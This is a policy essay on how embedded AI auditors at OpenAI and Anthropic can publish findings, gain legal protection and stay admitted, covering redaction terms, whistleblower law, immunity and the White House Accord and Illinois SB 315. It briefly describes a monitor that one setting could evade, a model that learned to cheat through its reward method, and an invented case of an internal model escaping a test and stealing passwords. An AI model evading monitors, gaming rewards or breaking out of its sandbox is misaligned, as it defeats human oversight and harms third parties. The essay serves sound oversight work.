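Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this, since the results might show competitors what it will release next. But the restriction removes the part of the report most useful to outsiders, who can test released models themselves but have almost no other evidence about internal ones. A narrower rule could let Transluce describe a failure without identifying the model or revealing how capable it is.

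### Findings that start as a conversation

Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo Research could check the logs for a gap. If the logs are inconclusive, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

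A formal statement from OpenAI has some advantages for readers over an engineer's casual remark. Engineers misremember things, and a formal statement commits the company. A false attestation would also be more serious for OpenAI than one employee's mistake.

When Apollo Research's staff ask OpenAI for an attestation, they reveal what somebody told them, and it may be easy to guess who. An attaché can report a rumour home as unconfirmed without giving the host the source's name. Apollo's staff can protect a source only by finding independent proof or leaving the matter out. The list of approved employees makes the source easier to identify because it leaves fewer people to suspect.

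Employees have some reason to be careful. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three worked on safety there, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Their account is one side of an employment dispute and doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for helping an auditor. Still, an engineer deciding whether to mention the monitor would probably think of their dismissals.

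### Telling readers what is missing

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". It can describe how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. Transluce may say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it asked for and say whether OpenAI agreed.

Apollo Research has already told the public that OpenAI narrowed its pilot. It could hardly have done so under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, so the right to disclose such limits seems useful in practice.

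Readers can infer more from such a notice when developers rarely ask for cuts. In an invented example, one report in ten hides a serious problem, and the developer requests important cuts in 90% of those reports. If it also requests them in 60% of harmless reports, a notice of important cuts means the chance of a hidden problem is about 14%. If it requests them in only 10% of harmless reports, the chance is 50%. A narrow right to redact is therefore useful even when a developer abuses it, because readers have more reason to be suspicious of each cut.

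A notice that a paragraph is missing still doesn't reveal what happened. It can slightly damage the developer's reputation and perhaps prompt a journalist or legislator to ask questions, but a customer at risk from a flaw can't do much with it.

### Who reads the full report

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Transluce describes the committee as independent and can raise concerns with it directly. If OpenAI's executives do not settle a dispute about redactions, the committee hears it.

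A few people above OpenAI's management can compare the full report with the public one. This gives executives a reason not to cut too much, and it is better than letting only the company's own lawyers see the full report.

The committee is less independent than an attaché's home government, however. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The committee's own membership matters more than the overlap across the whole board. But even a committee of outsiders would belong to the organisation that controls the host, so sending it the full report is like sending an attaché's report to a senior office of the receiving state.

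Transluce's announced terms also don't require the committee to respond to the report, act on it or tell the public anything. If the committee reads about a serious problem and does nothing, people who don't know about the problem can't criticize the committee for ignoring it.

### Why developers want some findings kept confidential

Security is the developers' best argument for holding back findings. During its work at Anthropic, METR found that a monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Charnock and colleagues explain that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and removed it from monitoring entirely. Publishing this before the flaw was fixed would show people how to avoid the monitor.

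The flaw is now public, so security often justifies delaying a finding rather than cutting it permanently. The repair period that Constantin describes in OpenAI's principles needs a firm limit, with extensions only for a stated reason. Otherwise a developer could keep a finding secret by leaving the repair unfinished.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. For example, a method for rewarding a model may be both the company's main advantage and the reason the model learned to cheat. Competitors could copy the method if Transluce published it, but readers couldn't check the explanation if OpenAI cut it.

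Developers also worry that auditors will carry secrets to rivals. Proposed measures include having the developer's staff watch auditors at work and barring auditors from working at two developers at once. These measures address leaks by individuals, so a developer that adopts them should need less control over the published text. But observers would make conversations with employees more guarded, a serious drawback when a company laptop and access logs might catch the same leaks.

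Reuters notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. This gives them a financial reason to call bad news a trade secret, so someone other than their executives should be able to check such claims.

The third reason is that, in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but it may lose that protection if it shows them to an outsider. Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes, incident reports and unredacted reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them. The auditor's full report to the committee could create a similar problem, since an auditor's notes lack the protection from the host's courts that an attaché's papers have.

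This risk is real, but it is a weak reason to keep findings from the public, because people harmed by an AI system may have a good claim to see the incident report. A better reason is that lawyers might otherwise advise developers to show auditors less or write less down. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle a court's demand. Legislators could go further and let developers give privileged documents to accredited AI auditors without losing the privilege against other parties, as American banks already can with federal banking regulators.

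### Proposals for wider reporting

A developer could announce only that a review took place, or let the auditor publish a summary. Charnock and colleagues instead want detailed quarterly reports that cover the review's scope, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed.

The developer would see the draft and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a follow-up saying which recommendations it would adopt and how, and report periodically on its progress. This public follow-up would help a good deal, because a company can otherwise welcome a critical report in public and then ignore it.

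A senior employee responsible for safety would be formally accountable for the company's response to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, the most serious concerns would go to a government body if the company's governance had failed to address them.

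Leicht proposes a much shorter route, in which embedded evaluators have "a direct line to the agencies" and the phone number of someone in government who can intervene. An official could also ask them to describe a developer's safety practices. The evaluators would supply information but could not order the company to do anything. The government would decide whether to act.

His model is closer to an attaché's in one respect, because the auditor would report to a government that can put pressure on the host. It also has a similar weakness for the public, who might hear nothing if the government preferred to keep a report quiet, perhaps because it used the developer's models itself. He admits that his plan leaves a lot to the executive, and he would prefer a law.

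### One undisclosed incident, traced step by step

Suppose Transluce's staff are reading transcripts of old tests at OpenAI. They discover that a model used only inside the company once broke out of a test and copied customers' passwords from another firm's server. In this invented case, OpenAI noticed at the time and repaired the test environment, but told nobody outside the company.

| Who might learn of it | Under Transluce's terms | Under the proposals of Charnock and colleagues |
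|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's managers | When Transluce tells them, or when they see the draft report | The same, and a senior safety employee must oversee the response |
| The Safety and Security Committee | When Transluce raises the concern, or in the unredacted report | When someone escalates it as serious or unresolved |
| The public | Not from Transluce, because the model is internal-only | In the next quarterly report, perhaps without sensitive details |
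| The government | The announced terms set out no route | If the company and its board fail to deal with it |
| The firm that lost the passwords | Only if OpenAI or the committee decides to tell it | From the public report at the latest, if the report identifies the firm |

Under Transluce's terms, the auditors would tell only people who work for OpenAI or sit on its parent foundation's board about the incident. The firm's customers could keep using their passwords without knowing they had been stolen. Hugging Face noticed the July attack on its own, but a less alert victim might never find out.

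The result might be similar if OpenAI had since released the model. An undisclosed incident is non-public information, so OpenAI could ask for its removal. Transluce could dispute the request as far as the committee. If it lost, it could say that the removal had affected its conclusions. But those conclusions concern the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, so few readers would guess that the missing passage described a theft.

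Apollo Research would have a stronger argument under its terms, because OpenAI could not object merely that the incident looked bad. OpenAI could still object that the details would expose a weakness or reveal how it tests its models. A sensible compromise would be to publish one sentence saying that a model had broken into another firm's server, without explaining how.

The quarterly report would probably make that sentence public, but perhaps not quickly. If Transluce found the transcripts just after one report came out, the next could be three months away, and the customers need to change their passwords today. The proposed route to government is also slow, since it is available only after the company and its board have failed.

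Leicht's phone call could reach an official the same afternoon. The official could then warn the firm or ask OpenAI to do it. But an early suspicion may be wrong, and Leicht himself fears officials will overreact to incidents. Auditors should probably use the direct line only when people outside the company are still in danger, and should tell the developer at the same time so it can correct a mistake. Other findings can wait for the committee and the quarterly report.

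In its background note on its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI recognises its employees' right to make reports to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. An engineer who knew about the stolen passwords could go to one of those agencies, but an embedded auditor would have to work out whether the contract allowed it.

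## What legal protection would an embedded auditor need?

If an auditor at OpenAI phoned a government agency about stolen passwords, the company could sue for breach of contract and for disclosing its secrets. An attaché who sent the same news home would be immune from both claims. The auditor would have to rely on a mix of American laws developed mostly for employees, journalists and accountants.

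### Lawsuits by the developer

The most obvious legal claim against an auditor is for breach of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep what they learn confidential. Showing that a report was true is no defence, because the NDA may forbid disclosing true information. American courts are generally reluctant to enforce an NDA against someone who reports a crime to the authorities, but the details vary by state. The clearest federal rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law. An auditor who learned that a developer had lied to investors about a break-in could therefore tell the SEC, but the rule doesn't cover telling the victim of the break-in.

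The developer could also sue over trade secrets, but 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), enacted in 2016, gives auditors a defence. An individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Nor is an individual liable for revealing a secret in a court document filed under seal. The defence covers any individual, so an auditor doesn't have to be the developer's employee to use it.

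The provision has several gaps. It does not mention breach of contract, so a claim under the NDA might survive. It does not cover a disclosure to the public or to a colleague at another evaluation organisation. An organisation such as Transluce may not count as an "individual". And many of the problems that worry AI auditors, such as a weak monitoring system, may not be illegal. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, narrows that last gap a little. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an auditor who suspects a breach of either rule has a legal violation to report.

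The whistleblower defence in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) does not always end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the defence, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because the facts about his purpose were not yet clear. An auditor might therefore pay lawyers for a year before winning, whereas a diplomat's immunity normally stops a case at the start.

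Computer-misuse law is a particular worry for people whose job is to attack a company's safeguards. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not exceed his access when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though he did it for a bribe. An auditor's motives should therefore matter less than which systems the developer has opened to them. But the court left open whether a contract alone can put a file off limits, or whether there must be a technical barrier such as a password. It is therefore unclear whether an auditor would break the law by opening a folder that their agreement excludes but their laptop can open.

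Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

Defamation is probably the developer's weakest claim. The developer would have to show that a statement was false, and a prominent company would probably also have to show that the auditor knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. California lets defendants ask a judge to dismiss weak claims about speech on public issues early in the case, and if the judge agreed, the developer would usually have to pay the auditor's legal fees.

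A company that cannot win a libel case may instead sue over how its critic got the information. The social media company X did this in 2023 after the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, published reports about hate speech on X. The company alleged breach of contract and computer misuse. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. An embedded auditor would find such a suit harder to defend against than the non-profit did, because the auditor would have signed a detailed contract and used the developer's own systems.

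### Negligence claims and subpoenas

If an auditor reports that a model's safeguards work but overlooks a flaw that later helps someone cause an accident, the victims may sue the auditor as well as the developer.

Courts have long worried about negligence claims against financial auditors by people other than their clients. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court largely limited negligence claims to the auditor's client, though people the auditor meant to influence can sue over careless misstatements.

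Those cases concerned lost money, and courts are more generous to people who suffer physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher, although it had neither made nor sold the shoes. An AI auditor who declares a model safe may be open to a similar suit, while one who publishes a list of tests and their limits is at less risk. The law thus gives auditors a reason to avoid the clear conclusions that the public most wants from them.

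Anyone suing a developer can ask a court to subpoena the auditor's notes or testimony, even if they have no dispute with the auditor. A judge may limit a demand that is too burdensome or would expose trade secrets, but American law has no general privilege for AI auditors.

Two cases from the federal appeals court in Boston suggest how judges might treat an embedded auditor's notes. In 1998 the court refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their notes and recordings of interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. In 2012 it allowed a subpoena for Boston College's interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army because British police were investigating a murder, even though the researchers had promised confidentiality. An auditor's notes may therefore be reasonably safe from a company in a commercial dispute but much less safe from the police. An attaché's notes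 would be inviolable in both situations, and the attaché would not have to testify.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract should require the auditor to tell the developer about any subpoena, where the law allows, and to seek a protective order or confidential treatment for sensitive material. This gives the developer time to object, but the judge still decides.

### Do whistleblower laws cover auditors?

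SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing whistleblowers, but only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Embedded auditors do similar work but have a different employer, so the protection does not cover them. The protection also has a high threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that a reported danger must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law separately protects employees who report that a developer has broken its transparency rules.

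The federal proposals would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment would also protect contractors, which makes it more promising for auditors.

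An embedded auditor may not be a contractor in the ordinary sense. METR's staff work for METR, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. A court might treat the organisation as the contractor and leave its staff unprotected, or decide that an unpaid evaluator provides no service to the company. Congress could settle this by naming independent auditors and their employees in the legislation.

The Supreme Court faced a comparable question in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Two people who worked for private firms that ran mutual funds said their employers had retaliated after they reported suspected fraud. The funds had no employees of their own. The court held 6–3 that a whistleblower law written after the Enron scandal also covered people who work for a public company's contractors, because otherwise almost nobody in the mutual fund industry could use it. However, the case concerned retaliation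 by the workers' own employers. A similar rule would help an Apollo Research evaluator whom Apollo dismissed to keep OpenAI happy, but it would not clearly stop OpenAI from ending Apollo's contract.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An auditor with perfect legal protection would still learn little if employees were afraid to talk. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

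OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a later statement that the company had acted "after a thorough investigation". OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

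The researchers replied in a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about whether OpenAI could still monitor its latest model. Each had a different story about the dismissal itself:

- Korbak, METR's technical contact, said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
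- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

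We can't tell from these accounts who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the researchers are the only source for the reasons they describe. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone for handling secrets carelessly, even when the recipient is an auditor it invited. But if OpenAI had given Korbak written rules on what he could tell METR, either side could now point to the rule he had or had not broken.

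The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI has kept working with METR, but it restricted which employees Apollo Research could talk to freely. No public evidence connects that restriction to the dismissals.

Existing law would probably not have helped Korbak much, whatever he told METR. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include outside auditors. An engineer who reports a serious risk to the attorney general therefore has more protection than one who reports it to an embedded auditor, even though the auditor's job is to ask about such risks.

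Legislators could protect employees who answer an accredited auditor honestly by treating their answers like reports to a regulator. Federal rules already give nuclear workers similar protection by forbidding a plant's owner from punishing an employee for giving safety information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Until there is such a law, a developer could promise in its agreement with the auditors not to punish employees for good-faith answers, and could let employees enforce that promise.

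Retaliation would still be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Several federal whistleblower laws shift the burden of proof in such disputes. Once the worker shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The same test would suit employees who talk to auditors.

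### What a contract can protect

The quickest protection for auditors is a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one in 2024 for outside researchers who test AI models, along with a technical safe harbour to stop companies from suspending the researchers' accounts. The idea comes partly from cybersecurity, where the American agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research that follows their published policy as authorised and promise not to sue over it.

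Charnock and colleagues would put the safe harbour for embedded auditors in the agreement with the developer. The agreement would protect testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed process, and would state when that protection ends. It could also preserve any whistleblowing rights the auditors have. Charnock and colleagues argue that without such terms, auditors may test less or soften their conclusions for fear of being sued.

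A safe harbour deals well with NDA, trade-secret and computer-misuse claims, because the developer is the party most likely to bring them. It would also reduce the uncertainty that *Van Buren* left, since the developer would have authorised the testing in writing. It is harder to protect an auditor who goes outside the agreed scope. Following a suspicious log into an out-of-scope system may be the most valuable work of the visit, but the safe harbour would not cover it. A better clause would cover honest mistakes about scope as long as the auditor told the developer promptly and kept no copies.

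The agreement should also leave auditors free to criticise the developer. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Auditors should not own equity in the developer, but a non-disparagement clause in their contract could still silence them.

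No contract between an auditor and a developer can bind an injured customer or a prosecutor. For customers' claims, the developer could offer an indemnity, which is a promise to pay the auditor's legal costs and any damages. This would appeal to an auditor that is a small non-profit, which one large lawsuit could bankrupt. But after a catastrophe the developer might be insolvent. The auditor would also depend on the developer for money just when their interests diverged most.

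The SEC has long held that an accountant is not independent if the client indemnifies the accountant against the accountant's own negligence, because this removes a strong reason to be careful. AI auditors should probably follow the same rule. The developer could reasonably pay for lawsuits caused by its own false information, while the auditor's employer or an accrediting body insured against the auditor's mistakes.

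Brundage and colleagues want both governments and developers to create safe harbours for auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection leaves no "liability gap". Without the second condition, people hurt by a bad audit could find that nobody can be held responsible.

### Immunity for court monitors and international officials

American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial decisions, and courts extend it to some of the people who help them, such as special masters and receivers. Whether they receive it depends on the work they do, not their job title. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter whose late transcript had delayed a prisoner's appeal, because recording what people say does not require the kind of discretion judges exercise.

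Monitors who check whether an organisation is obeying a court order can have this immunity when they act within the order. Court-approved settlements with American police departments also commonly exempt the monitor from liability for claims arising from the monitoring. Some of these settlements restrict when the monitor may testify in other cases, which also deals with the subpoena problem.

An embedded auditor's work resembles a court-appointed monitor's, since both spend months inside an organisation and judge whether it keeps its promises. But a monitor's immunity comes from the court, which normally appoints one only after someone has sued. If a state settled a case against a developer, the judge could appoint METR's staff as monitors and protect them. That would help in only a few cases, usually after something had already gone wrong.

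International officials offer a broader model. A 1946 convention gives United Nations staff immunity for their official acts (functional immunity) and gives experts on UN missions similar protection. The immunity applies even in an official's own country, which matters because most of the people who could audit OpenAI or Anthropic live in the United States.

The case of Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, comes close to what an auditor would fear most. As a UN expert on the independence of judges, he told a magazine in 1995 that he was looking into complaints that business interests had manipulated Malaysian courts. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia, and the claims against him eventually totalled about $112 million. The UN secretary-general said Cumaraswamy had spoken as part of his mission, but the Malaysian courts did not treat this as conclusive. In 1999 the International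 Court of Justice advised that he was immune, and that national courts may set aside the secretary-general's view only for the most compelling reasons.

Cumaraswamy was a private lawyer working in his own country when companies sued him over a public statement about his findings. An evaluator in San Francisco could face a similar lawsuit. Cumaraswamy's protection worked because an institution other than his critics decided first whether he had been acting in his official role.

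The United States gives similar immunity to the staff of international organisations, but only if the country takes part in the organisation under a treaty or an act of Congress and the president has designated the organisation. METR and Apollo Research do not qualify because they are private bodies. Governments could create an international AI agency whose inspectors would qualify, but they are unlikely to do so soon.

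International immunity can also leave people who are harmed unable to win compensation in court. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because the organisation was immune. An auditor's error is unlikely to cause harm so directly, but a law that gives auditors immunity ought to have a way to compensate people already in place when the first serious case arises.

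### Could an auditor be a diplomat?

A government can give almost anyone a diplomatic title if the host state agrees. In 2014 St Lucia made a Saudi businessman, Walid Juffali, its representative to a UN shipping agency in London. When his former wife, Christina Estrada, sought a financial settlement, he claimed immunity. A High Court judge called the appointment artificial. In 2016 the Court of Appeal ruled that judges should not question whether the appointment was genuine. It still let Estrada's claim go ahead, because Juffali lived permanently in Britain and was therefore immune only for official acts.

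The same limit would apply to most AI auditors. If Britain appointed an American researcher to its Washington embassy and sent her to work at OpenAI, the appointment would need American consent under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention. As an American, she would then have immunity only for her official acts under Article 38. Congress could give her the same functional immunity directly, without a diplomatic appointment.

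A British national living in London could get full immunity if Britain posted her to Washington, but diplomatic immunity would suit the work poorly. She would represent the British government, so OpenAI and its customers could reasonably doubt her neutrality. The American government could expel her, perhaps at OpenAI's request. She would also be immune from legal action over car accidents and unpaid rent, which have nothing to do with auditing. Attachés need such broad immunity because the government hosting them controls the police, whereas a company does not.

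The private contractors at Votkinsk had diplomatic-style immunity by treaty, but they worked in a foreign country. Auditors working in their own country need narrower protection under ordinary law.

### A draft functional immunity

A statute could give accredited auditors immunity on terms like these:

- **People.** The immunity covers individuals whom an accrediting body has assigned to a developer, and colleagues elsewhere who review their findings.
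- **Acts.** It covers testing, questioning staff, keeping notes and reaching conclusions within the agreed scope, including honest mistakes about the scope. It also covers reports to the accrediting body, the developer's board and named government agencies, as well as public reports that have gone through the agreed redaction process.
- **Effect.** Nobody may sue or prosecute the auditor over these acts, or use a civil subpoena to get the auditor's notes or testimony. The protection continues after the assignment ends.
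- **Exceptions.** It does not cover taking model weights, trading on inside information or tipping off someone who does, giving secrets to a competitor, accepting bribes, knowingly publishing falsehoods or deliberately causing damage. Private acts, such as drunk driving, have no protection.
- **Compensation.** If someone suffers harm because an auditor was careless, they may sue the accrediting body, which must carry insurance.
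- **Waiver.** Only the accrediting body may waive the immunity. It must do so when the immunity would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the auditing programme. A court can review a refusal.
- **Sources.** A developer may not punish an employee for answering an auditor's questions honestly.

Some examples show where the lines would fall:

| What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reports that a monitor missed an attack, and the developer sues for libel | Immune, unless the auditor knew the report was false |
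| Opens an excluded folder by mistake, then tells the developer | Immune |
| Warns a named government agency about stolen passwords | Immune |
| Sends an unpublished finding to a friend at a rival developer | Not immune |
| Copies model weights to a private drive "for further testing" | Not immune |
| Sells shares in the developer's largest investor before a damaging report | Not immune |
| Overlooks a flaw that later injures someone | The victim may sue the accrediting body |

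The exception for inside information needs to cover trading in other companies' shares, because an auditor who never owns shares in the developer could still profit from trading in a chip supplier, a cloud provider or a competitor. The exception for model weights should apply regardless of the auditor's motive, because thieves could steal a copy from an auditor who meant no harm. If an auditor needs to run tests outside the developer's systems, the developer can authorise it in writing.

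Developers might fairly object that they could no longer sue an auditor over a leak that fell short of theft, such as a careless remark in a restaurant. They could instead claim damages from the accrediting body, much as American chemical companies can claim them from the government. This would compensate the developer without ruining the auditor over a slip. To discourage carelessness, the accrediting body could still dismiss the auditor or withdraw their accreditation.

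If the accrediting body controls the waiver, it may protect its own staff to avoid embarrassment. Giving the developer control would be worse, since the developer is the most likely to sue. The Cumaraswamy ruling suggests a sensible middle course, in which a judge accepts the body's view that an act was part of the job unless there are strong reasons to reject it. The judge should decide this before the two sides exchange documents, or the auditor could face the same long and expensive wait as the defendant in *Unum*.

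An auditor's notes could be protected from civil subpoenas without leaving accident victims short of evidence. The developer would still have the logs and incident reports the auditor read, and victims could demand them from the developer. Victims would lose access only to the auditor's own notes of conversations, which are the records most likely to identify an employee who spoke up. Prosecutors investigating a serious crime could still get those notes with a judge's approval, as they did with confidential interviews in the Boston College case, so auditors should not promise their sources complete secrecy.

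A developer could provide much of this protection by contract now, by promising not to sue auditors, demand their notes or punish employees who talk to them. It could not waive its customers' rights or limit a prosecutor's powers, so the compensation and subpoena rules need legislation.

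## What can oblige a developer to admit auditors and keep them?

Immunity from lawsuits would protect auditors once they were inside a developer, but it would not make the developer admit them or let them stay. States hesitate to expel attachés partly because they could lose their own officers abroad in return, as Britain did in 2024. A developer that ended METR's visit would face no such loss, because it has no staff posted at METR or at a government agency. Some other consequence would have to deter developers from refusing auditors or sending them away.

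By December 2026, the United States and Europe had several measures that might oblige developers to admit auditors, only some of which were law. These would have developers hire an outside auditor or evaluator, which is a much smaller demand than giving one a permanent place inside the company.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised to monitor their models' risks, set up technical controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

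The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

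The accord also carries no penalty. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with scope for federal legislation later. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and it might bring a claim against one that publicly promised an auditor and hired none. But such a claim would be much harder to make against a company that hired a weak auditor.

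Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, agree on a narrow scope, sign the contract on 31 December and meet the deadline. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the gap she describes is still easy to exploit.

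The accord also does nothing to keep an auditor in place. A company could hire one in December and dismiss it in February without missing a deadline. Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In October it announced employee-like access for METR, citing both the accord and its own earlier pledge, which, unlike the accord, called for embedded evaluators.

Seven companies made similar promises to President Biden in 2023. Some called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that governments that treat voluntary commitments as permanent may have no enforceable accountability after a decade. The accord's deadlines are at least an improvement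 on the 2023 promises, because anyone can ask on 1 January which companies have not hired anyone.

### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It is the first American law to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the duty applies to large developers, meaning those that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must then have an independent third party audit its compliance with the law every year and assess its internal controls.

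SB 315 is much more specific than the accord about the auditor. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days.

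Only the attorney general can sue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and the penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the smallest company covered by the audit rule takes in $1 million in less than a day. Fines of that size would not deter a large developer that badly wanted to keep auditors out, although the publicity might.

SB 315 requires an annual audit but does not require anyone to work at the developer between audits. It does preserve the auditor's post, because a developer that dismisses its auditor must find another in time for the next audit. A contract between OpenAI and Transluce cannot ensure that. However, the developer picks the replacement, which a state receiving a defence attaché cannot do.

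*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits test companies against their own standards. A developer that promises little in its safety framework will therefore find it easier to pass. But testing developers against their own commitments could also help resident auditors. SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. If Anthropic committed in its framework to giving METR desks, it would have to keep METR there or publicly justify the change, and the annual auditor could check which it had done.

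The Illinois law could still be weakened or overturned before 2028. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which, according to the Stern Center, industry had heavy influence. Much of the technology industry also lobbied against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Congress could also override the Illinois law before the first audit.

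### Licensed verifiers in the states and in Congress

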